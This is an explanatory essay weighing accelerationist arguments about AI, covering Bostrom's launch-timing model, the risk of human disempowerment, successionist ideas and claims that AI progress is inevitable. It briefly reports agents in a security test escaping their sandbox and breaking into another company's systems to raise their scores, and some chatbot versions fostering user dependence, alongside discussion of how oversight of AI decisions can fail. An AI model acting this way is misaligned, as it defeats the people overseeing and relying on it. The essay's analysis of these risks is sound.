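Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls it "a form of murder" to prevent an AI that would have saved people. He gives no figures, but they are easy to supply. About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or roughly 0.7 per cent. Suppose that AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, but that building it might kill everyone. Waiting a year would then cost the lives of 0.7 per cent of us. It would also save lives, in expectation, if researchers used the year to make AI safer. If we count only people alive today, the two sides roughly balance when

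cut in the chance that everyone dies = share of people who die in a year × share of those deaths that AI would prevent

If AI would prevent every death, the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.3 per cent. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.07 points is enough, for example from 10 per cent to 9.93 per cent.

The true figure may be closer to a tenth, at least in the early years. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have had drugs that cure it since the mid-twentieth century. Even if an AI found a cure for every disease, factories would still have to make the drugs and clinics would have to give them out.

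The break-even cut also changes if we count years of life. If AI cured diseases but didn't slow ageing, the people it saved might live another 10 years on average, while the average person would lose about 40 years in a disaster that killed everyone. The break-even cut would then be a quarter as large.

Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent, and that a year of research would remove a tenth of it, should therefore wait, because the gain of 1 percentage point is more than 0.7. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent would gain only 0.1 points from the same research, and so should go ahead if AI would prevent every death but wait if it would prevent only a tenth of them.

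"Murder" is the wrong word for either choice. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted more evidence of its safety. If the drug had been harmless, her delay would have kept a useful medicine from people without preventing any harm. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

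### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that a tiny cut in risk could justify an enormous delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and finds that they would often do best to move fast, even at a high risk. He doesn't claim that future people should be left out, only that it is worth knowing what follows if they are. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

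His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

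A more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk every year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln [p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if we launch today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong includes these results:

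| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

When research is very slow, waiting gains so little that launching today can be better, even with a 50% chance of failure. A short wait is enough when research is fast, and the longest waits are best when research moves at an intermediate speed.

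Bostrom then adds some complications. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years without them. It rises to 11.3 years if people care 3 per cent less about each further year in the future, falls to 6.7 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and rises again to 8.4 if people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives.

He also distinguishes the time before anyone can build such an AI from a pause between building it and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the AI is built, when researchers can test the actual system. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before release or, if researchers can run informative tests, use the results to decide when to release it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Andreessen's objection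 to "any deceleration" would rule out the pause.

The short waits depend largely on a simplification. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, regardless of age. The real rate is about 0.7 per cent, because most people's deaths are decades away. In the case with a 20 per cent risk and a 10 per cent yearly reduction, another year of research cuts the risk by 2 points, which is well worth the wait if 0.7 per cent of people die in the meantime. With the real death rate, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly a decade, by which time the risk would be about 7 per cent. This correction doesn't affect the 97 per cent figure, which compares launching now with never launching.

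The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk. An ageing billionaire who runs an AI company may therefore have reason to launch sooner than would suit most of the people whose lives he would be risking.

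In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions their consent. He thinks AI companies should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a step, and he doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. Replying to a similar objection on LessWrong, Bostrom said that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it.

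That defence is fair, since the paper explicitly doesn't recommend a policy. But readers can easily miss the distinction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

### Surviving without control

Bostrom compares developing AI to heart surgery, but a patient who survives surgery still runs his own life. The comparison doesn't cover an outcome in which people survive but AI runs their lives for them.

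Bostrom uses "doom" to mean human extinction. He notes that the acceptable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence could exceed 97 per cent, "plausibly as high as 100%", because such an AI might not kill everyone. Under his basic calculation, the launch would count as a complete success even if the AI made every important decision from then on, as long as it let people live in comfort for 1,400 years.

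The simpler calculation about a year's delay also leaves out loss of control. Suppose that launching today carries a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 30 per cent chance of leaving everyone alive but permanently without control. Another year of research would lower the chance of losing control to 20 per cent but wouldn't change the chance of killing everyone. If we count only deaths, the delay causes 0.7 per cent of people to die and has no benefit. Now suppose that permanently losing control is a tenth as bad as dying. Cutting its probability by 10 percentage points is then worth as much as cutting the risk of death by 1 point, so waiting is better. The two choices are equally good if losing control is about 7 per cent as bad as dying.

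So the calculation doesn't address the fear that AI will disempower people without killing them. Andreessen can truthfully say that delay may cause deaths, but this doesn't show that people would stay in charge.

A defender of the calculation could count control as part of quality of life. If a year without control were half as good as a year now, the 1,400 years would be worth 700, and launching would still be better than never launching as long as the risk of extinction was below about 94 per cent. People who want a very long life above all else may find this convincing.

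But people use control to correct mistakes, as well as enjoying it for its own sake. If the AI turned out after fifty years to have a badly mistaken idea of what makes people happy, they would live with that mistake for another 1,350 years and have no way to change it. We therefore can't assume that the quality of life without control would stay at whatever figure we chose for it.

One LessWrong reader objected that people also care about things such as living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help by explaining things better, and that most people already use devices they don't understand. He is probably right about understanding, but people can understand how their world works and still have no power to change where it is heading.

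Häggström is angry at the paper, but he says that Bostrom doesn't favour replacing humans with AI. Bostrom openly accepts a risk of death in this calculation, but he leaves out the question of handing over control, so he makes no case for it there.

### When the tool makes the plans

The accelerationist argument that people would stay in charge depends on AI remaining a tool. A lever moves a load further than your arms could, but you still control which way the load moves. This suggests that we can test whether a machine amplifies its user by asking whether the result would change if the user wanted something different.

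The AI that drafts the tenant's defence passes this test, because it would have written a letter conceding the case if she had asked for one. Suppose instead that she asks an AI to take care of her housing. It decides that the case isn't worth fighting, agrees a date for her to leave, and rents her a flat in another town. She may well be better off, but her wishes had much less influence on the result. If the AI had also decided what she ought to want from a home, her wishes would have had almost no influence. An AI that chooses the goals as well as carrying out the work no longer amplifies its user's power, even if the result is good for her.

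Andreessen still describes AI much as he did in 2023. At the start of 2026, his firm re-released *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation about his manifesto. When the podcaster Joe Rogan challenged him in May to sell AI to the audience, Andreessen called it a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, an image from the manifesto, and said it extends everyone's intellect. Spider's Web complains that he first stammered for half a minute and then gave no example of anything AI would help a listener do. According to his firm's summary of the interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he argued that AI is less a replacement for people than a layer of "cognitive augmentation".

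A month earlier, Andreessen had listed agents and recursive self-improvement among the rewards of eighty years of research, according to Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026). Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and recursive self-improvement, which means AI building better AI, are the developments that least fit the picture of AI as a lever.

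Agents can already act in ways their users never asked for. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test got out of their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them score higher. This shows that an AI, unlike a lever, can pursue the goal it has in ways its makers don't want. It isn't evidence that the agents chose their own final goals, because people had set the test.

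Accelerationists can reply that people usually gain power by delegating. A woman who hires an architect gets a house she couldn't have designed herself. She sets the budget, can reject the plans, and owns the finished house. Alice, who owns a company that she can't understand but still controls, is in the same position. On this view, AI will do the work and choose most of the intermediate goals, but people will keep ownership and the final say. They could also use a second AI to check the first, as house buyers hire a surveyor.

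This is a good reply to anyone who thinks delegating to AI already means giving up control, but it doesn't settle whether ownership would still protect people once AI did nearly all the work. To use the final say, an owner must be able to notice when something is going wrong while she can still stop it. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day for a company and its owner has time to review 20. If the AI picks the 20, it determines what she sees. If a faster AI makes 10,000 decisions, the share she can review falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A second AI can help her choose which decisions to review, but then she also needs a reason to trust the second AI.

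AI companies would have to solve this problem before people could safely delegate the running of a society. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks how anyone could build very powerful AI without handing power to it, and thinks the companies have no plan for this. He suggests that perhaps nobody should build such AI if the only ways to avoid a handover are even worse.

In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, rejects a "handover" of society to AI. He wants a future in which all humans have "greater agency and empowerment", and Andreessen wants much the same. Wang strongly believes this future is possible, but thinks the whole industry will probably have to leave its "default path" to reach it.

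## The critics' case that acceleration accepts loss of control

Critics who say that accelerationists accept human disempowerment usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Building AI faster makes it more likely that people will lose control of the future.
2. The people who want it built faster know this.
3. They press on anyway and oppose the safeguards that would make it less likely.
4. So they accept the loss of control.

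The claim that AI developers know the risks got unusually direct support in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest, saying that people in the industry sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity before the decade was over. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, reports that Coxon put the chance at about 10 per cent and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly agreed. Anyone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance has to give disempowerment at least as much, since extinction would also end human control.

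Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* makes the charge most bluntly, pointing out that almost everyone who makes such predictions keeps going to work. The author thinks these people want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue about how to build it rather than whether to.

That doesn't describe all of them. Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, notes that leading figures in Silicon Valley have begun to call publicly for a slowdown. Marc Andreessen, who opposes "any deceleration", doesn't believe that people will lose control. Someone who shared Amodei's estimate of the danger and Andreessen's politics would plainly accept disempowerment, but a critic has to find a real person who holds both views.

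Wolf Tivy says in Palladium that such people exist. He describes a typical "doomer accelerationist" as someone who works at a big AI lab and thinks the work will probably kill everyone, but still considers speeding it up the best or only thing to do. On good days, this person hopes that building AI will teach us how to control it. Tivy gives no names, but the lab employee who told Teslo that he expected permanent disempowerment nearly fits this description.

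### Which part of the argument each side denies

Faster development plausibly raises the danger because people need time to check what they have built. Suppose testers need six months to examine an AI system. They can keep up with one release a year, but if a company releases a new system every three months, then after two years it has released eight and the testers have finished four. Häggström (2026) expresses a similar fear in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. He cites a November report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, on how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's research. He concludes that AI may soon build the next generation of AI without human researchers, and he wants someone to pull the emergency brakes almost at once.

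Guillaume Verdon is less afraid of speed than of one state or company getting far ahead, which he thinks fast, decentralised development prevents. His argument assumes that speed keeps AI spread out, but a race can also produce a single winner. Nick Bostrom's argument, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is more careful because he defends speed only until researchers have a real system to test.

Other accelerationists say they know of no danger. Tivy calls one group "naive optimists". They told him that technology has always been good and that AI will be the best technology yet. When he asked how anyone would control it, they often seemed uninterested in whether their view was true. He contrasts them with "honest extinctionists", who think people benefited from technology only because nothing else was intelligent. This second group expects AI to end the human monopoly on intelligence and wants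 to go ahead with it, so the critics' charge fits them, though they don't regard it as an accusation.

Others, including the founders of e/acc and the AI companies, say they support alignment. But someone can support alignment research and still oppose limits on the pace of AI development. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, to keep people in control by having aligned AIs monitor other AIs and stay ahead of them. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz adds that most AI leaders know how unwelcome a handover of control to AIs would be.

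Finally, some people grant the rest of the critics' case but deny that anyone "accepts" loss of control, because nobody can accept what nobody can stop. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon comes close to this view when he says that an organisation, whatever its original goal, ends up hastening the machine future and giving more of itself to it. He adds that betting on that future has been the best predictor of success for decades. But while a large reward explains why people join in, it doesn't show that they had no choice.

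### Wanting it, accepting it, risking it and being wrong

We would judge an engineer who opens a dam and destroys a village very differently depending on why she did it and what she knew. If she wanted to get rid of the village, she intended the result. If she wanted to save a city and knew that the village would flood, she accepted the flood as a side effect. If she wanted to sell more electricity and knew that there was a one in ten chance of a flood, she was reckless. If a bad map had convinced her that the village was on a hill, she was mistaken.

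One way to tell whether someone intends an outcome is to ask whether they would think their plan had failed if it didn't happen. By this test, Nick Land intends human disempowerment. When Tivy told him that we had to make sure the system kept serving human purposes, Land politely called him a monkey socialist. Land thinks that succeeding at this would only preserve stupidity. Andreessen, by contrast, would be delighted if people stayed in charge, and so would most of the people who build AI.

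Accepting a harmful side effect can be justified. Philosophers in the Catholic tradition, starting from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, developed a rule called the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, you may do something good that you know will also cause harm, provided that you don't want the harm, the harm isn't your means to the good, and the good is large enough. Most versions add that there must be no less harmful way to achieve the good.

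The doctrine could excuse an accelerationist who wants AI to cure cancer, because a cure would work just as well if people stayed in control. It could not excuse one who wants AI to rule because people rule badly, since that improvement would come from taking decisions away from people.

The employee also told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI would still be much better than everyone dying, which was his greatest fear. That reasoning justifies accepting the lesser harm if those are the only two possibilities, but not if his company could also choose not to build such an AI.

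Many people who worry about AI but keep building it are more like the engineer who gambles. The Model Penal Code, which has shaped criminal law in much of the United States, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is surely substantial. Whether it is justifiable depends on what would happen otherwise, and AI companies often say that their rivals would build the same thing anyway.

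Suppose five companies are racing to build advanced AI, and the risk of losing control of it is 10 per cent. If one drops out, the other four carry on and the risk falls only to 9.8 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that its own departure would achieve very little, although together they create the whole risk. A company can use this to defend its refusal to stop alone, but not a refusal to join an enforceable agreement under which all five would slow down. A good way to find out whether a company accepts the risk is therefore to see how it responds when offered such an agreement.

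Mistakes can be blameworthy too. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who had doubts about an old ship, talked himself out of them, and sent it to sea full of emigrants, where it sank. Clifford thought the owner sincerely believed the ship was safe but was guilty because his evidence gave him no right to believe it, and would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived. Andreessen's claim that people will "always" be the masters of technology may be sincere in the same way. If so, a critic can blame him for not looking hard enough at the evidence, but that is different from accusing him of accepting that people will lose control.

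### A few people deciding for everyone

Even if a gamble is justified, it matters who agreed to it. Torres quotes Sam Altman admitting that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people "get to decide what happens to me". That question applies whatever Altman's motives are.

According to Futurism, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that people who want AI to take over think the public can't be trusted on this topic, because a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. He thinks that few people hold this belief, but that those who do occupy "stations of great influence".

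Opinion polls suggest that most people wouldn't permit the development of superhuman AI on present terms. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for another campaign group, ControlAI. Sixty per cent supported a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

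Both sponsors want limits, and it is easy to favour proof of safety when the question mentions no drawback to waiting. Support could be lower if the questions mentioned that medicines would arrive later or that a rival country might get there first. The American figure also combines people who would welcome superintelligence once it was safe with people who never want it. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 64 per cent and 5 per cent. The bigger limitation is that the polls covered only Americans and Britons, who together make up about 5 per cent of humanity. None of these figures measures support for replacing humans, a much more radical proposal than building a superhuman machine.

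People could not pass laws to undo a permanent loss of control over AI. Accelerationists can say that inventors have never needed permission and that nobody held a referendum on the printing press, but people who disliked what printers did could pass laws about it afterwards, and often did. The enormous number of people who already use AI is also weak evidence of public consent, because someone who pays for a chatbot to help with letters has not thereby agreed to a loss of human control.

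A more serious difficulty is that nobody has consented to a delay either. A woman with a disease that AI might cure in five years could complain that cautious voters are gambling with her life. Since neither going fast nor going slowly can have everyone's consent, we need a way to decide that is fair to the people who lose. Olle Häggström's standard, the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, is very demanding, and no existing institution could apply it. But majority decisions have the advantage that the losing side can campaign to reverse them. The woman could try to end the delay the next year, whereas people who had voted against handing control to AI could not try again after losing.

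### A choice presented as a necessity

In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, former technology executive Mike Brock objects on political grounds to the slogan "accelerate or die" because it leaves people only one acceptable option. In his view, e/acc treats innovation as following a fixed path that people must accept rather than direct. If that were so, there would be nothing to debate and anyone who wanted a debate would just be in the way, which Brock thinks is why e/accs call their critics "decels". He wants technology to remain subject to democratic accountability and people's consent, but he doesn't oppose technology itself.

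People can avoid arguing for a choice by calling it necessary. A council that says "the road has to be widened" avoids explaining why it chose the road over the trees. But some things are necessary, and saying so isn't authoritarian. A bankrupt council, for example, has to cut spending. Brock therefore needs to show that people could direct AI, which he mostly takes for granted. Kulveit supplies part of the missing argument in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He says that complete technological determinism ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together, and he notes that some people are working on this.

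Brock's description fits some accelerationists better than others. Land thinks that no human controls the process. Verdon says both that nobody can stop progress and that the world is very steerable, so the description fits only his first claim. Andreessen explicitly endorses the view that the future is open.

"Authoritarian" usually describes rulers whom people can't remove. Verdon wants many small communities that people can join and leave, which sounds like the opposite. Brock could answer that voters can't remove the head of a technology company either, and that leaving a community doesn't help if every community faces the same AI. That makes e/acc undemocratic about one very important decision. Constitutions also contain some decisions that ordinary majorities can't change, but people adopted those constitutions and can amend them.

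Brock goes further and calls Andreessen's manifesto a kind of fascism, because it glorifies speed and power. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* includes a passage that gives him some support, in which Andreessen adapts a line about struggle and beauty from Filippo Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist manifesto and later helped to write the Fascist one. But Andreessen borrows Marinetti's style without the political programme, since Mussolini's government made business serve the state and Andreessen wants the state to leave business alone.

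The historian Jill Lepore worries less about AI than about the people who control it. In her conversation with Hedges, she describes a small elite who want to replace liberal democracy with automated systems and who promise endless abundance without work. She connects them with the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, whose members wanted engineers to run society. If that is the plan, the immediate danger is rule by a few people, though they might later find they can't control the systems either. Lepore thinks there is still time to put those systems under public oversight.

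Tivy sees the claim that AI's victory is inevitable as a trick to demoralise anyone who might resist and then draw them to the winning side. He remarks that the same claim could just as well lead to the opposite conclusion, since if the gods have a plan that you can't affect, "maybe it's not your problem". He worries most that people will give up their power to act before any machine has tried to take it.

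Tivy also thinks this habit reaches well beyond accelerationists. He met a startup founder who said he was defending human interests against the machine but had given algorithms important decisions because he thought people were corruptible. Tivy sees the same distrust in the rule of law and double-entry bookkeeping, which replace personal judgement with procedure. The comparison is partly fair, but a parliament can repeal a law that works badly.

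Tivy proposes that individuals build up their own power and stop worrying about the destiny of the species. That might be good for those individuals, but it is a weak answer to disempowerment, because five AI companies that each pursued their own ambitions without regard to the rest of us would be racing one another.

### Kulveit on why successionist ideas spread

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) asks why people come to believe that AI should replace humanity, and leaves aside whether they are right. He argues that the belief relieves several uncomfortable tensions. People who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, but they also want to see themselves as heroes. They are sad that machines may make human achievements irrelevant, they dread a catastrophe, and they want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries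 that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with warnings that AI might end it.

Successionism relieves all five at once. Builders who accept it can believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good even if there are no people in it. Kulveit says other beliefs can also provide this relief, such as "the risk is not that high" or "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) He thinks successionism is a less common solution, assembled from ideas people already had: contempt for human beings as mere apes, the campaign against speciesism, the comparison of AIs with children, and faith in historical destiny.

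He adds that AI systems can now spread such ideas themselves. A chatbot that claims to be conscious and bonds with its user may win more attention and loyalty than one that doesn't, though AI companies have reasons to train their products to sound harmless. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argues that cultural evolution running on AI would threaten humanity's existence. The title refers to events in southern Africa in 1856 and 1857, when many Xhosa people killed their cattle because of a prophecy that this would bring back the dead and drive out the British. Tens of thousands starved. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to lose believers, but if machines can hold and repeat it, its survival depends less on what it does to people.

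An obvious objection is that explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. One reader pointed out that the fear of AI can be explained in the same way, since the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of its appeal is the feeling of knowing an important secret. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) almost does this, listing nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier technological apocalypses that have not destroyed civilisation, and suggesting that the demand for apocalypses exceeds the supply. But it concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which we should judge separately.

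Kulveit replied that some ideas, like stopping at red lights, spread because they are useful and need no special explanation, but successionism doesn't help anyone predict events, build things or cooperate. It could still be spreading because it is true, but he doubts it. He thinks questions about ultimate value are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer, and he says that close to no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he has in mind. One exception is the philosopher Derek Shiller, who defends at least a gentle kind. Kulveit's reply works only if the arguments for successionism are bad, and we have to read them to find out.

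His theory can be tested. If these tensions drive the belief, it should be more common among people who work close to advanced AI. But the same pattern would appear if people who already liked the idea of successors were more likely to take jobs in AI. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking employees what they believe when they join a lab and again three years later. Another reader doubted that the tensions are common, suggesting that most successionists assume progress is good and never feel the sadness.

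Kulveit's essay ends with nine direct arguments against successionism, several of them about timing. He allows that some future humanity might choose to hand over control, but says that people could first become much wiser, individually and together, and should leave the choice until then. A reader who hopes for a union of humans and AI answered that this is unrealistic, because AI improves far faster than people and the United Nations has existed since 1945 without ending war. That may be true, but it is at least as good a reason to slow AI down as to let it take over.

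Another of the nine points out that successionist arguments often begin with the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, and end by assuming that whichever kind we get will be good. The second claim is much stronger. Faggella recognizes this, which is why he wants to reject unworthy successors.

Kulveit also warns against mistaking skill at persuasion for moral insight. Some versions of ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would want that model to run the world. A more capable AI could argue far better for its own succession, whether or not it deserved to succeed us, so being convinced by one would be poor evidence that we should step aside.

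He is less persuasive when he says we should be suspicious of claims to know the "arc of history" because every genocidal ideology has made them. Many movements that did no harm have made them too, so his point is a good reason to examine such claims more closely, but it doesn't refute them.

Kulveit also thinks that much of what is good about people is too subtle to put into an argument, and that we understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk destroying them forever. He says most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. He denies that people alive now have any right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might come later, or against the wishes of ancestors who struggled to get us here. The appeal to ancestors' wishes is the weakest of these arguments, since many of them also wanted us to keep serfdom. The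 others have considerable force because extinction is irreversible, whereas our grandchildren could reverse a mistaken decision to keep humanity going.

### Torres on "pro-extinctionism"

Émile Torres's objection to the word "successionism" is part of a wider criticism of the technology industry. From 2009 to 2019, Torres belonged to what Torres calls the TESCREAL movement, an acronym that covers transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related outlooks. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) considers this the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley and argues that most of its adherents want posthumans to take over from our species. They disagree about whether those posthumans should be new machines or transformed versions of themselves. Torres calls both camps "pro-extinctionist" and complains that Häggström and Vox have drawn attention only to the first.

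Torres divides the programme into creating posthumans and then replacing humanity with them. Some people want only the first step and hope that the two species will live side by side. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it hopeless. Torres expects posthumans to run everything and to get rid of humans quickly, because humans would be useless to them but would use land and energy.

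What happened to horses suggests a different outcome. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1920, when they still did much of the work, and only about 3 million by 1960. Cars and tractors had made most of them useless, but horses didn't die out, because people liked riding them. Their numbers had come to depend on what another species enjoyed. If this is any guide, Torres's argument is better evidence that posthumans would disempower us than that they would make us extinct.

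But even if coexistence always ended in extinction, people who hope for coexistence wouldn't necessarily favour extinction. They would be mistaken about where coexistence leads. Torres often calls people "pro-extinctionist" because of what Torres expects to happen, though the term sounds like a description of what those people want.

Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up to have a company preserve his brain so that someone can digitise it. This is evidence that he wants to go on existing, but not that he wants humanity to die out. Amodei has written that uploaded minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he also says they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, so the label rests on a prediction about what his hopes would lead to.

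The label fits Eliezer Yudkowsky better, if Torres reports his views accurately. Torres quotes him wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, and says that he compares continuing to have biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. Here Yudkowsky is judging whether people like us should exist, and his view resembles Shiller's that humanity should eventually make way for better lives. But Yudkowsky is also among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence now, so his case doesn't link pro-extinctionism with acceleration.

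The word "posthuman" adds to the confusion. Transhumanists apply it to anyone who has at least one capacity far beyond the present human range. A woman who took a drug that kept her healthy until she was 300 could therefore count as posthuman, even if she was otherwise unchanged. If everyone took the drug, our species might in some technical sense have come to an end, but few people would mourn it. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of such ideas, Ćirković (2026) objects to treating transhumanism and antihumanism as symmetrical.

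Torres's criticism is stronger against people who dismiss the question of what would happen to everyone else. The woman with the drug chose to take it. If posthumans ran the economy and the government, people who refused to become posthuman could have no say in either, even if nobody had forced them to change or wanted them dead.

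## Whether AI development can be steered at all

The critics' charge fails if nobody can change where AI development is going. Richard Sutton and the founders of the company Mechanize each argue that the outcome is already settled.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton thinks that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four reasons in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*:

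1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step is true, but countries don't need a single point of view to agree on one limit. In 1987, governments that agreed on little else decided to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which was easier because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. The second step has no date, so "eventually" could mean 2030 or 2130. The third is a prediction about what people will choose to do, which is what the two sides disagree about.

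The fourth step fits the history between humans and other animals better than the history among humans. Israel offered Albert Einstein its presidency in 1952, and he turned it down. Power also depends on who controls the weapons, the courts and the electricity supply, and an AI would start without any of these unless people handed them over. But a machine much cleverer than Einstein that sought power might persuade people to hand them over, so this step becomes more plausible the further the third one goes.

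Even if all four steps hold, humans need not lose control. Sutton's prediction would also come true if people used AI to make themselves cleverer and stayed in charge. Sutton told Patel that the outcomes could be good or bad, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. But if succession is coming whatever people do, they can't refuse it, so it won't be voluntary for anyone who doesn't want it.

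In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton goes from "inevitable" to "good" in a single sentence. He says we can see AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" we should embrace it with courage and pride. Verdon, arguing from physics, makes the same unexplained jump from where the universe is heading to what people should do.

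Sutton gave Patel a better reason for pride, one that doesn't depend on inevitability. He said that dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things that it designs and understands. He added that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian who wanted to be rid of the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change would follow.

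### A future that is "already written"

Mechanize wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that people can delay the stream with barriers but can't stop it from reaching the bottom.

Barnett and his co-founders' main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were the norm in science and lone discoveries the exception. Whole societies converge as well. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately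 for more than 10,000 years, yet when they met in 1519 both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The founders infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that societies find it when they are ready.

They then apply this to AI, arguing that machines that do a whole job will outcompete machines that help a worker. A better vacuum cleaner still needs someone to push it, for example, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. They say that a country that refuses such machines will fall far behind, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for someone else to bring it about.

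The invention of the telephone is good evidence that the world would have had one without Bell, because Gray was working on one too. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone who could build a technology is under the same limit, because nobody was trying to stop either man. Suppose that ten teams each have an independent 30 per cent chance of building some machine in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent, and if one team gives up it is still 96 per cent. If a rule that binds all ten cuts each team's chance to 3 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 26 per cent. Over ten years that chance would still reach 95 per cent, but the average wait would grow from about one year to nearly four.

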